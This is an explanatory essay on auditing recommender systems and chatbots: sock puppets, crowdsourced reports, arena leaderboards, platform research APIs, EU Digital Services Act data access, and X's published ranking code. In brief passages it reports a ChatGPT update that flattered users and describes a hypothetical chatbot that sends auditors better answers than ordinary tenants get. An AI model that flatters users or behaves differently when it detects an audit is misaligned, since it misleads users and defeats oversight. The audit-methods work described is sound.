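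Suppose the association runs 100 accounts with fluent histories and 100 with halting ones, with half of each group in London and half in Leeds. The chatbot mentions a free law centre in 60% of its London answers and 40% of its Leeds answers, however the user writes, so both groups average 50%. If bot detection removes 40 London accounts from the halting group only, that group's average becomes:

(10 × 60% + 50 × 40%) / 60 = 43%

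The association would find a 7-point gap that the chatbot did not create. Comparing the groups separately within each city removes the gap, but only if the association has recorded whatever the losses depend on. An audit should report how many accounts and pages it lost and kept in each group. Morosini and colleagues checked their losses and found no evidence that they differed between conditions.

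### People on the other side of a fake account

Fake accounts usually break a vendor's terms of service, and they raise further ethical questions when they deceive people rather than just give a recommender a false viewing history. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes a 2011 study in which 102 automated accounts connected with more than eight thousand Facebook users who did not know the accounts were fake. The paper recommends that an ethics board review such studies and that researchers tell the users afterwards.

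Even a sock puppet that contacts nobody can affect other people. Its views and likes may make a video look more popular, and an advertiser may pay to reach a customer who does not exist. Mosnar and colleagues used few accounts, concentrated on videos so popular that a few extra views hardly mattered, and afterwards undid the actions that could be reversed. Morosini and colleagues did not let their accounts write posts. Harvey and colleagues chose a low-stakes product and asked it only questions that Amazon had published.

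The association could follow the same principles by using only as many accounts as its calculations require and staying within the vendor's limits. Its puppets should not send enquiries to real landlords or advice lines, whose staff would spend time on invented tenants. It should also collect as little personal information as possible, because scraped pages often include the names and comments of people who never agreed to take part. Hu and colleagues kept one set of real search queries private because they could not anonymise it.

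Vendors have good reason to remove automated accounts, since propagandists and fraudsters use them too. Mosnar and colleagues want platforms to exempt accounts that serve legitimate research. An exemption would prevent many of the losses, but if researchers had to register their accounts to get it, the vendor would know which users were auditors.

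## Crowdsourced audits and data donated by users

A real user's account has years of history that a sock puppet lacks, and the vendor cannot easily tell that the user is helping with an audit. The tenants' association could ask its members to install a browser extension, send in old conversations, report bad answers or spend an evening testing the chatbot together. It could also consult a public arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers.

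| Form | What auditors collect | From whom | What they can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | What a product displays while volunteers use it, sometimes with their ratings | People willing to install it | What the product showed these users, and how often |
| Donated account history | Past conversations, searches or viewing records | Users who choose to share them | What these users received over months or years, including before the audit began |
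| Incident reports | Accounts of things that went wrong, ideally with a transcript | People who notice a problem and take the trouble to report it | That a kind of failure exists; its frequency only with further data |
| Bias bounty | Demonstrations of unfair behaviour, usually for a prize | People with the skill and time to compete | Which faults a determined search can find |
| Guided group testing | Test results and participants' explanations of them | Small recruited groups | Which harms people recognise, and why they object to them |
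| Public arena | Votes between two anonymous answers | Visitors to a website | Which answers these visitors prefer |

### From single complaints to patterns

In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to learn which YouTube videos volunteers regretted watching. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its recommendations. FairFare, which gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, had a clearer effect, because its statistics helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

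Other collections are harder to turn into evidence about one product. The AI Incident Database mostly holds news events involving any AI system, so its totals partly reflect what journalists choose to cover. Bounties and public contests target particular systems. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) mentions Twitter's 2021 bounty for bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON where more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several companies. But organisers usually treat each finding as a fault to fix, and contestants look for faults that will score, so the number of findings is a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet those faults.

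Dai and colleagues propose a permanent system they call aggregated individual reporting. People who use a particular AI system, or are affected by it, submit accounts of specific bad experiences. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the AI system behaves, and acts when certain patterns appear.

Two American databases show why combining individual reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing the complaints together. Analysts search the vaccine reporting system VAERS for side effects reported unusually often, and have repeatedly found real ones.

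Complaints on social media sometimes act as an unplanned crowdsourced audit. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, complaints spread so widely that OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. That fault affected nearly everybody and produced funny screenshots. If a chatbot misread eviction notices for a few hundred people learning English, their complaints would probably not go viral.

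Vendors and outside groups both have drawbacks as administrators. A vendor could withdraw a bad update immediately, but it could also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside group can publish what it finds, but it has to rely on publicity or the courts to force a change, and it needs money for as long as the system runs. UberCheats, a browser extension that once won praise, no longer exists.

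### Equal harm, unequal reports

Suppose 100,000 fluent writers and 100,000 learners of English each ask the chatbot one question about an eviction, and 5% of each group get bad advice. Fluent writers report 2% of the bad advice they get, but learners report only 0.5%, perhaps because the form is in English or they don't realise the advice was wrong.

| | Fluent writers | Learners |
|---|---|---|
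| Questions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Bad answers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Reports | 100 | 25 |

Judging by the reports, the chatbot fails fluent writers four times as often as learners. Dividing by the number of questions doesn't help, since that corrects only for group size, and these groups are the same size. Worse, if learners actually got bad advice four times as often, each group would send in 100 reports and the data would show no disparity.

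The association can estimate the total number of failures, including unreported ones, from a reference sample that does not depend on complaints. For example, it could invite randomly chosen tenants from each group to share their eviction conversations, good and bad, and ask housing advisers to mark 1,000 from each group. If the advisers found 50 bad answers in each set, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two failure rates would run from about 0.7 to 1.5, which rules out a fourfold difference. A 5% failure rate across each group's 100,000 questions would mean about 5,000 failures per group, so the 100 reports from one group and 25 from the other would represent reporting rates of about 2% and 0.5%. The association should record who declined the invitation, because refusals can bias this sample too.

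Without a reference sample, an auditor can still calculate what the reports would imply under an assumption about reporting. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, derive a lower bound:

relative risk ≥ over-representation / b

Relative risk is a group's failure rate divided by the average for all users. Over-representation is the group's share of reports divided by its share of users. The auditor has to assume a value for b, the largest factor by which the group's reports per failure could exceed the average. If a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and b is 1.25, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4.

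In the eviction example, fluent writers are 50% of users but send 80% of reports, so they are over-represented by a factor of 1.6. They report 2% of their failures, against an average of 1.25%, so the true b is also 1.6 and the bound is correctly 1. If the association had assumed that b was 1.25, it would have concluded that fluent writers suffer at least 28% more failures than average. It could not tell from the reports alone which value is right.

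Dai and colleagues tried their method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They took each group's share of vaccinations from a separate government dataset and assumed that no group sent false reports at more than twice the average rate of reporting. One version of the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 by 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. This is encouraging, but doctors had already drawn attention to myocarditis. The test also relied on the government's count of who had been vaccinated, and outsiders have no comparable count of who uses a chatbot.

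Complaints can also increase while a product stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and can declare both bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and changes in the prompts did not explain the trend. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

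If tenants complain that the chatbot has gotten worse, the association should therefore rerun its archived questions before blaming the vendor. It could also ask tenants to compare old and new answers without telling them which is which, since people's preferences between two answers seem to drift less than their judgments of a single answer.

### Testing in groups

Reports depend on people noticing problems, and a structured session can help them notice more. WeAudit, a tool for auditing image generators, guides users through exploring prompts, inspecting the images, reflecting on possible harms, reporting them, and discussing and verifying findings. According to Park and colleagues, users in a field study lasting several weeks found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and the practitioners who received the reports considered them useful enough to act on.

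A whole group of auditors can also miss the same problem. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops in which 21 people, recruited through a university campus, audited a search engine for Wikipedia. The participants compared a simple keyword-matching system with a neural one that gave much better results for queries such as "famous doctor". They identified many possible harms, from misrepresented groups to wider social effects. But they did not notice that the researchers had manipulated one set of results, partly because they had come to trust the neural system.

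The tenants' association would face the same danger. If a chatbot is usually right about deposits, tenants may check it less carefully when it is wrong about a court date, and most could not spot the legal error anyway. But tenants know better than lawyers what a frightened person would type, so the association could have tenants write the questions and housing advisers mark the answers.

No crowd can cover everything people might ask. Even 500 volunteers sending 20 questions each could easily miss a rare failure. If the failure affected only notices in Welsh and no volunteer had such a notice, adding more volunteers of the same kind would not help.

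### Dividing the work between people and AI

AI can generate far more test cases than volunteers can. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to invent everyday decisions based on an official survey of how Americans spend their time. GPT-5.4 then played fictional people grouped by race, gender identity or political ideology, with 20 in each group, and chose one of two actions for each person. The researchers kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the characters in every other political group did.

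Next, 500 American adults made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases, picking the one that more urgently needed a review for bias. Participants who judged the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices still showed a pattern, with 70 of the 306 cases ranking clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random. Participants prioritized high-stakes decisions and cases in which a whole group acted identically. The size of the gap between groups affected their choices only for political ideology.

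Such a ranking should not settle which harms matter, because participants' explanations show that some dismissed a difference because it fitted their own stereotypes. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another found it realistic. Participants gave cases about gender identity the lowest priority overall, even though some of those cases had extreme gaps.

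The atlas also cannot show how common these biases are, because the researchers searched for them. If a scenario produced no significant difference, their program could try again up to three times. With four attempts at the 5% threshold, a pairing with no real difference would have up to a 19% chance of producing a "case". Luck probably doesn't explain most of the atlas, since two other models reproduced the order of the groups in more than 92% of the 306 cases. But those models played the same characters, so some differences may come from the characters' descriptions. A model may also behave differently when it plays a conservative character than when it works for a conservative user.

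Park and colleagues had 71 people try to make a shopping chatbot fail, both with and without AI assistants that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With the assistants, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the flags and drafts with few changes. The association could use the AI's suggested attacks but have its advisers mark each answer before seeing the AI's verdict.

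### Private data and missing volunteers

A donated conversation about an eviction may name the landlord, describe a neighbour's drinking or mention a child's illness. The tenant can consent to sharing it, but the other people it mentions have not agreed. The donation software could remove names on the tenant's device before sending the conversation, though the remaining details might still identify someone. A browser extension should record only the chatbot's pages, and its makers should consult a lawyer, since vendors have threatened some extension projects with legal action.

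Audits for discrimination also need personal data such as ethnicity. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, asked 833 European job seekers when they would share such data to check hiring software for bias. When asked directly what mattered, participants emphasised privacy, including the type of information and how the system would protect it. When they chose between realistic scenarios, the audit's purpose and the payment had more influence. They trusted research centres more than companies. They were also more willing to share when asked for more data, perhaps because they thought it would make the audit more useful. But these were survey answers, and people may be more careful when handing over real records.

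The scenarios used multi-party computation, which lets two organisations calculate a statistic without pooling individual answers. Suppose 1 stands for an applicant's ethnic group. A trusted organisation picks a random number, say 37, keeps 1 + 37 = 38 and gives the hiring company 1 − 37 = −36. Neither number alone reveals the group, but their average is 1. A secure program can use both numbers to calculate each group's hiring rate without showing anyone's ethnicity. The applicant still has to trust the organisation that splits the number, so the preference for research centres matters even with this protection.

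Volunteers who drop out can distort the result as much as people who never join. Suppose 1,000 tenants agree to report on their cases and 100 of them get bad advice. If half of those 100 lose their homes and stop responding before they report the bad advice, while only a tenth of the other 900 drop out, the auditors will count 50 failures among 860 people, a rate of 5.8% when the true rate was 10%.

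Some reports will also be false. People already coordinate to flood websites with hostile reviews, and anyone can edit a transcript. The association could check a random sample of reports by asking for a link to the conversation on the vendor's site. Repeating the question is a weaker check because the chatbot may answer differently.

### How vendors shaped an arena's rankings

A vendor can influence a crowdsourced result without faking a single vote. Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, turns visitors' votes into a score for each model. On its scale, the expected chance that model A beats model B is:

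P = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of decisive votes. Since AI companies advertise their rankings, small leads can be valuable.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish a score only for the one they chose to release. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

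Picking the highest of several noisy scores produces a score that is too high on average. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena correctly replied that the gap was ordinary statistical noise because the margins of error overlapped, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high.

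The size of the advantage in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated the selection of the best variant, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulation's results depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. New votes remove the effect of luck, but a company keeps the advantage of having found the variant that arena voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models.

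That defence is weaker if the public gets a different model. In April 2025 the arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In the same statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the arena said it had released more than 2,000 of the entry's contests and added the publicly available version to the site.

The two sides also disagreed about whether developers were treated equally. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories between January and March 2025, and concluded that only some companies knew they could test privately. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if it had the capacity to test them. Developers that test often also receive more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and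 20.4% of all the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

The arena then changed some of its rules. If a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) marked the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. It also introduced a public list of retired models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) extended the provisional label to every model that had collected its votes before release. To get a score for a model available early on the arena, a company must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. But the arena did not adopt the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every variant's score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the rules, still allows companies to test multiple private variants,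 and the arena shares the results only with the company.

The votes need checking too. In May 2026 Arena corrected for a bias towards the left-hand answer in one new source of votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Deliberate manipulation is a bigger threat. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 past votes in *Leaderboard Hacking* to calculate that strategic voting could lift some models by as many as 20 places. The arena limits votes per internet address and screens for bots, but outsiders need the voting records to judge how well this works. In 2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind its public leaderboard, but under the 2026 rules it commits to releasing only "a fraction of the data".

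## Research APIs and what they leave out

Arena decides how much of its voting data outsiders may see, and social media companies decide how much outsiders may see of what appears in users' feeds. Some of these companies offer a research API, a separate data channel for researchers they have approved. It can supply millions of posts without scraping, fake accounts or volunteers. But the company chooses which records to include, and an auditor with no other data to compare them with may never notice that some are missing.

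### From Social Science One to the Meta Content Library

In April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to share data with academics through Social Science One, an organisation that two American professors had set up to select research projects. Facebook spent almost two years working out how to protect users' privacy, and in 2019 the foundations funding the research threatened to withdraw. The main dataset, which covered links people had shared on Facebook, came out in February 2020. Facebook had added random noise to the counts so that nobody could identify individual users.

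The data also left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company could not infer. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed a discrepancy in 2021 when he compared the data with a report Facebook had published about its most widely viewed content. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. By then, academics had been working with the data for about a year and a half.

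Other channels closed altogether. Twitter had let approved academics collect up to ten million posts a month for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that it would end free access, and its plans for large users reportedly started at about $42,000 a month. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, accepts academics and non-profit researchers but excludes most newsrooms.

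### Two feeds compared with the official tools

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer measured how much of a user's feed two of these tools return. They ran one sock puppet account on Instagram during the 2024 American election campaign and one on TikTok before the February 2025 German election. Each account followed political figures, scrolled through the platform's recommendations and liked posts that a language model identified as political. The two accounts received over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours.

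Between March and June 2025, the researchers looked for those posts in the TikTok Research API and the Meta Content Library. TikTok's tool accepts the ID number in a video's web address, so they could look up each video directly. Meta replaces Instagram's IDs with its own, so they had to match the creators first and then search for each caption. They checked 114 posts by hand because the caption was missing or several posts shared it.

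| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from the feed available to researchers | About 75% | About 50% |
| Metadata fields available for those posts | 17% | 42% |
| Limit on requests | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a week |

Bekavac and Mayer attribute the losses to rules that exclude whole groups of posts, limits on how researchers may use the tools, and the removal of metadata, which is information attached to a post, such as its view count or a warning label. They could not calculate how much each rule contributed because neither tool gives a reason when a post is missing. Their percentages also come from a single politically interested account on each platform, at a time when vendors often moderate more heavily. The percentages could be quite different for an account that watched cookery videos.

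### Missing posts

Meta mainly excluded small accounts. For much of the study, researchers could get full data only on accounts with at least 25,000 followers, but smaller accounts produced 49% of the posts in the Instagram feed. Recommendation systems often show people posts by accounts they have never heard of, so follower counts don't reliably indicate how many people saw a post.

Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. Those rules would have excluded 11% and 2% of the same posts, respectively. The reported loss of about half therefore matches an earlier rule, which Meta had already relaxed when the researchers began their queries, and describes the 2024 tool better than the current one. The changes also show how much researchers' access depends on a vendor's definition of public data, since Instagram users could see all these posts throughout.

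Most of the videos missing from TikTok's research API were probably no longer on TikTok either. When the researchers checked on 4 March 2025, 76.7% of the videos were still online, close to the 75% they could get through the API. Users had deleted the others or made them private, or TikTok had removed them. This is a better result for the API than the 75% figure suggests, but the losses are still a problem for auditors because they were not random. Only 53.6% of the political videos were still online, compared with 79.2% of the rest.

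The effect on an audit can be large. Political videos made up about 9.7% of the TikTok feed, but their share of the videos that survived was:

(9.7% × 53.6%) / 76.7% = 6.8%

An auditor who studied only the remaining videos would underestimate the amount of political content in this feed by about 30%. At each check, at least 32% of the missing videos had already passed 100,000 plays.

Both vendors also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available, and TikTok makes them refresh their data at least every 30 days. Deletion protects a user who regrets a video, but it also destroys evidence about a false claim that reached a million people before TikTok took it down. Neither tool provides a code showing whether the user or the vendor removed a post, though such a code would reveal much less than the post itself.

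Other posts disappear before they reach the tools. A new TikTok video can take 48 hours to appear in the research API, and posts from a new account can take four days to reach Meta's library. Instagram Stories normally last 24 hours, so researchers get none of them. The sock puppets did not collect Stories or live broadcasts either, so the study cannot show how much of an ordinary user's viewing is left out.

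### Missing information about each post

For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 fields of data. The Content Library's API returned 100, and the version that researchers browse by hand displayed 14. In an older count, from July 2023, another team found 32 fields in TikTok's research API, compared with 186 in the data TikTok sent to a browser and 845 in the data sent to its Android app.

These percentages are only a rough measure of what auditors lose, because a trivial display setting counts as much as a moderation verdict. The names of the missing fields are more informative, and some suggest that Instagram records the outcome of a safety review, whether it has made a post harder to share, and how it detected AI-generated material. Meta does not document these fields, so Bekavac and Mayer had to infer their meaning from the names.

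Suppose posts about rent strikes get half as many views as other posts by the same accounts. Without an API field that records reduced distribution, an auditor cannot tell whether Instagram limited their distribution or people were less interested in them.

The numbers that the tools do supply may be wrong. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, a 2024 audit by Pearson, Silver and colleagues found that TikTok's research API often reported much lower engagement than the live site. TikTok warns that view and follower counts may lag by up to ten days. That could explain low counts for a new video, but not for one whose audience stopped growing months earlier. The delay matters most for the fast-moving events that auditors often want to study, since a rumour can spread and fade within ten days.

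### Limits on use

The sock puppet accounts saw between 200 and 300 posts a day. If each post takes one query, an auditor who follows one feed of 250 posts a day needs 1,750 queries a week, but Meta allows only 1,000. Meta also limits researchers to 500,000 comments a week, so collecting the comments on one post in the study, which had about 3.2 million, would take more than six weeks.

Researchers also have to analyse the data in an environment that the vendor controls or approves, rather than downloading it to work on elsewhere. They often need prior approval for their code and a review of anything they want to export. Meta forbids them to link its data with outside sources without its written agreement, so a researcher who wanted to compare the library with donated viewing histories would first need Meta's permission.

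The study arguably broke both companies' terms, which prohibit scraping and restrict combining research data with other records. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge the conflict and accept that rules against scraping help protect users' data from misuse. But they argue that nobody can check whether a research API is complete without an independent record of what users saw. Giglietto's discovery supports their argument, because he also needed a second source. Such a comparison might also expose a vendor that deliberately falsified its research data.

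### Public and internal data under Article 40

Until recently, a vendor could refuse any research project it disliked. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, now gives researchers two legal routes to data from the largest services. It applies to services the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

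| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers at a research organisation, after a national regulator has vetted them and their project |
| For what purpose | To detect and understand systemic risks in the EU | The same, and to assess what the vendor does about those risks |
| What they can get | Whatever the public can see in the product, in real time where technically possible | Data the public cannot see, such as records of what the system recommended or results of A/B tests |
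| Who decides first | The vendor | The regulator, usually in the country where the vendor has its EU headquarters |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, minors, health or fundamental rights. On either route, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than the project needs. The procedure for internal data opened only in October 2025. A vendor can ask the regulator to change a request if the vendor does not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

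The public route is open to more people, but it leaves more power with the vendor. The law does not define which data are publicly accessible, so Meta could set the threshold at 25,000 followers and then change it twice. Researchers have complained of waiting weeks or months for an answer. Some vendors have rejected projects because the research did not deal exclusively with systemic risks in the EU, and some ask to see a draft before publication. A regulator decides on applications for the internal route, but a small campaign group needs a partner at a university or similar institution to apply.

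### Fines and promises

The Commission issued its first penalty under the Act on 5 December 2025, fining X, formerly Twitter, €120 million. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* describes three breaches. X's paid blue checkmark misled users about who was genuine, its database of advertisements was inadequate, and it obstructed research by banning researchers from scraping public information and hindering official access.

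X then had to propose remedies. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to screen applications faster, provide free access to public data and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping it. The last promise may be the most useful to auditors, because it would let them check X's official data against what users see.

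The Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, judged the plan insufficient in June, partly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026 after clarifying several points. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit.

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission announced on 24 October that both companies appeared to have denied researchers adequate access to public data. It objected to burdensome procedures and to tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data, which is close to what Bekavac and Mayer measured. RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules* quotes Meta's denial that it broke the law. The findings are preliminary, and the companies can inspect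 the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Meta lowered its threshold to 100 followers 17 days after those findings. The Commission may not have caused the change, since Meta had made a bigger cut a year earlier.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission extended this regime to a chatbot by designating ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to meet the additional duties. The announcement gives risk assessments as an example and does not mention researchers, but Article 40 covers every service with this designation, so researchers should be able to use both routes from January.

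What researchers can ask for is less certain, because ChatGPT's designation under the DSA rests on its ability to search the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people in the EU use that function, but that many conversations involve no search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) had argued for classifying it as a mixture of search engine and platform.

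The Act requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for counting the chat function as one of these, but the question is unsettled. If regulators exclude it, researchers might get data about an answer that cites a web page but not about an answer to the same question that the model generates without searching the web.

The right to public data may also be less useful for studying chatbots than social networks. A chatbot's answer normally appears only to the person who asked, whereas a TikTok video can reach millions. Conversations that users publish would be available, but they are a small and unusual sample. Most of the data an auditor would want, such as how often ChatGPT searches and which sources it favours, is internal. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe a similar project already under way at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch,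 which is using the route for internal data to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

Suppose a tenants' group in Dublin suspects that ChatGPT cites worse sources when people ask about evictions in halting English. The group could find a university partner and ask the Irish regulator, which supervises companies with their EU headquarters in Ireland, to require OpenAI to share data on the sources ChatGPT cites in conversations in halting and fluent English. The application would have to present the problem as a systemic risk, perhaps discrimination, and explain how the researchers would protect private conversations. Any data they received would cover real questions from real accounts, which no outside test can fully reproduce. A tenants' association in Leeds could not use this process to study the advice its own members get, because the Act concerns risks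 within the EU.

OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable record of the advertisements it carries, a few months after announcing advertising in ChatGPT across Europe. Researchers who study who sees which advertisements could then compare this official record with the advertisements that appear on volunteers' screens.

### What X's published code shows

Vendors sometimes also publish part of their code. X released much of the software behind its main feed in 2023 and updated it in September 2025. At the first release, Musk said outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined how much the 2025 version reveals. They cite a 2025 review, which found that only one of 176 auditing studies had inspected source code directly.

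The release contains about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in full. The researchers started with the code that assembles the finished feed and worked backwards to find what supplies each part. They used Anthropic's Claude to help trace references and checked the results themselves. They recorded 13 dead ends, where running code depended on something X had not published.

The auditors also had to set aside code that the current feed never uses. X's release still contained parts of its 2023 system, including 36 references to settings that the new version no longer defines. One of those settings had let posts by verified authors bypass a filter. An auditor who didn't check whether the code still ran could have accused X of a practice it had abandoned.

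How much the researchers could learn varied from one component to another:

| What X published | Example | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its values | The main ranking system drops posts more than 48 hours old | How the rule works |
| The rule, without the values in use | A multiplier reduces the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow | What X can adjust, but not the current setting |
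| Only a request to another service | Grok, X's language model, labels posts as spam | That X's code can use the label, but not how Grok assigns it |
| Only a name | A table lists "evergreen" posts, which X can retrieve through extra channels | That the table exists |

The most consequential gap concerns ranking. For each post, a model predicts how likely the viewer is to like it, reply to it or react in other ways. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

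score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The published code has 30 such weights, all set to zero, and X supplies the real values when the system runs. In a document from 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a friendly post and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 4% chance of liking a provocative post and a 3% chance of replying. If likes and replies count equally, the friendly post scores 0.11 and the provocative post 0.07. If a reply counts 27 times as much, the friendly post scores 0.37 and the provocative post 0.85. The code is identical in both cases, so reading it can't show whether X's feed favours provocation.

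The release revealed features that outsiders could hardly have found by watching the feed. Grok can label a post as politically left, right or neutral, and the software can record how many posts of each kind it served to each viewer. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and the researchers found nothing in the release to contradict this. But both the labelling and the recording are off by default, and outsiders cannot tell from the code whether X has switched them on or what it does with the records.

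Language models make code audits harder in another way, because Grok might label the same post differently on a second attempt. Even with Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor could not be sure of reproducing an old decision, so auditors would also need the labels Grok gave each post, which X stores.

All these findings concern the published code, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs it. X published a separate, rewritten version in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it because X's help pages still referred to the older one.

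The audit is most useful for helping researchers decide what to request. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 release no longer applies those multipliers, but the ranking model still receives the checkmark as an input, with an unknown effect. Article 40(4) neither mentions source code nor rules it out. A vetted researcher could ask X to run a matched-pair test, scoring the same posts with and without the checkmark. But X would have to run the test on its own system, and the researcher would need a way to check that the scores X returned were the ones its users' feeds depend on.

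## When a vendor answers auditors differently from users

In 2024, Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms, to check how well the company was dealing with scams on Facebook and Instagram. Meta knew about the searches, and its staff cleaned up the results, according to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, a 31 December 2025 investigation based on internal documents.

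Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent advertisements in Meta's ad library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted apparent scams from both the library and Meta's platforms. They wrote that they wanted to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 scam advertisements a week, and on the last four days they found none. A prominent legislator told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the rule, but Reuters does not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason.

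Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because deleting a scam from the library also removes it from the platforms. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year.

Stone is right that the deletions protected people. But the regulators were also using the search results as a sample, and the clean-up made that sample unrepresentative. Suppose Japan had 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' keywords found 500 of them. Deleting those 500 would leave 9,500 in place, but the regulators' searches would find none.

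Meta then extended the tactic to other countries, compiling keyword lists to "mimic what regulators may search for". It also had its systems rescreen advertisements whenever they appeared in a new library search, so searching could remove the evidence. Scams that nobody searched for did not get this second check. An earlier article in the same series, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reports that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud.

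### Deception and ordinary differences

Fairwashing means making a system look fair to an auditor while it treats real users differently. A chatbot vendor would be fairwashing if it recognised the tenants' association's account and sent the association's questions about evictions to a better model than other tenants get. The Japanese clean-up differed slightly from fairwashing, because the library still showed what was on the platforms.

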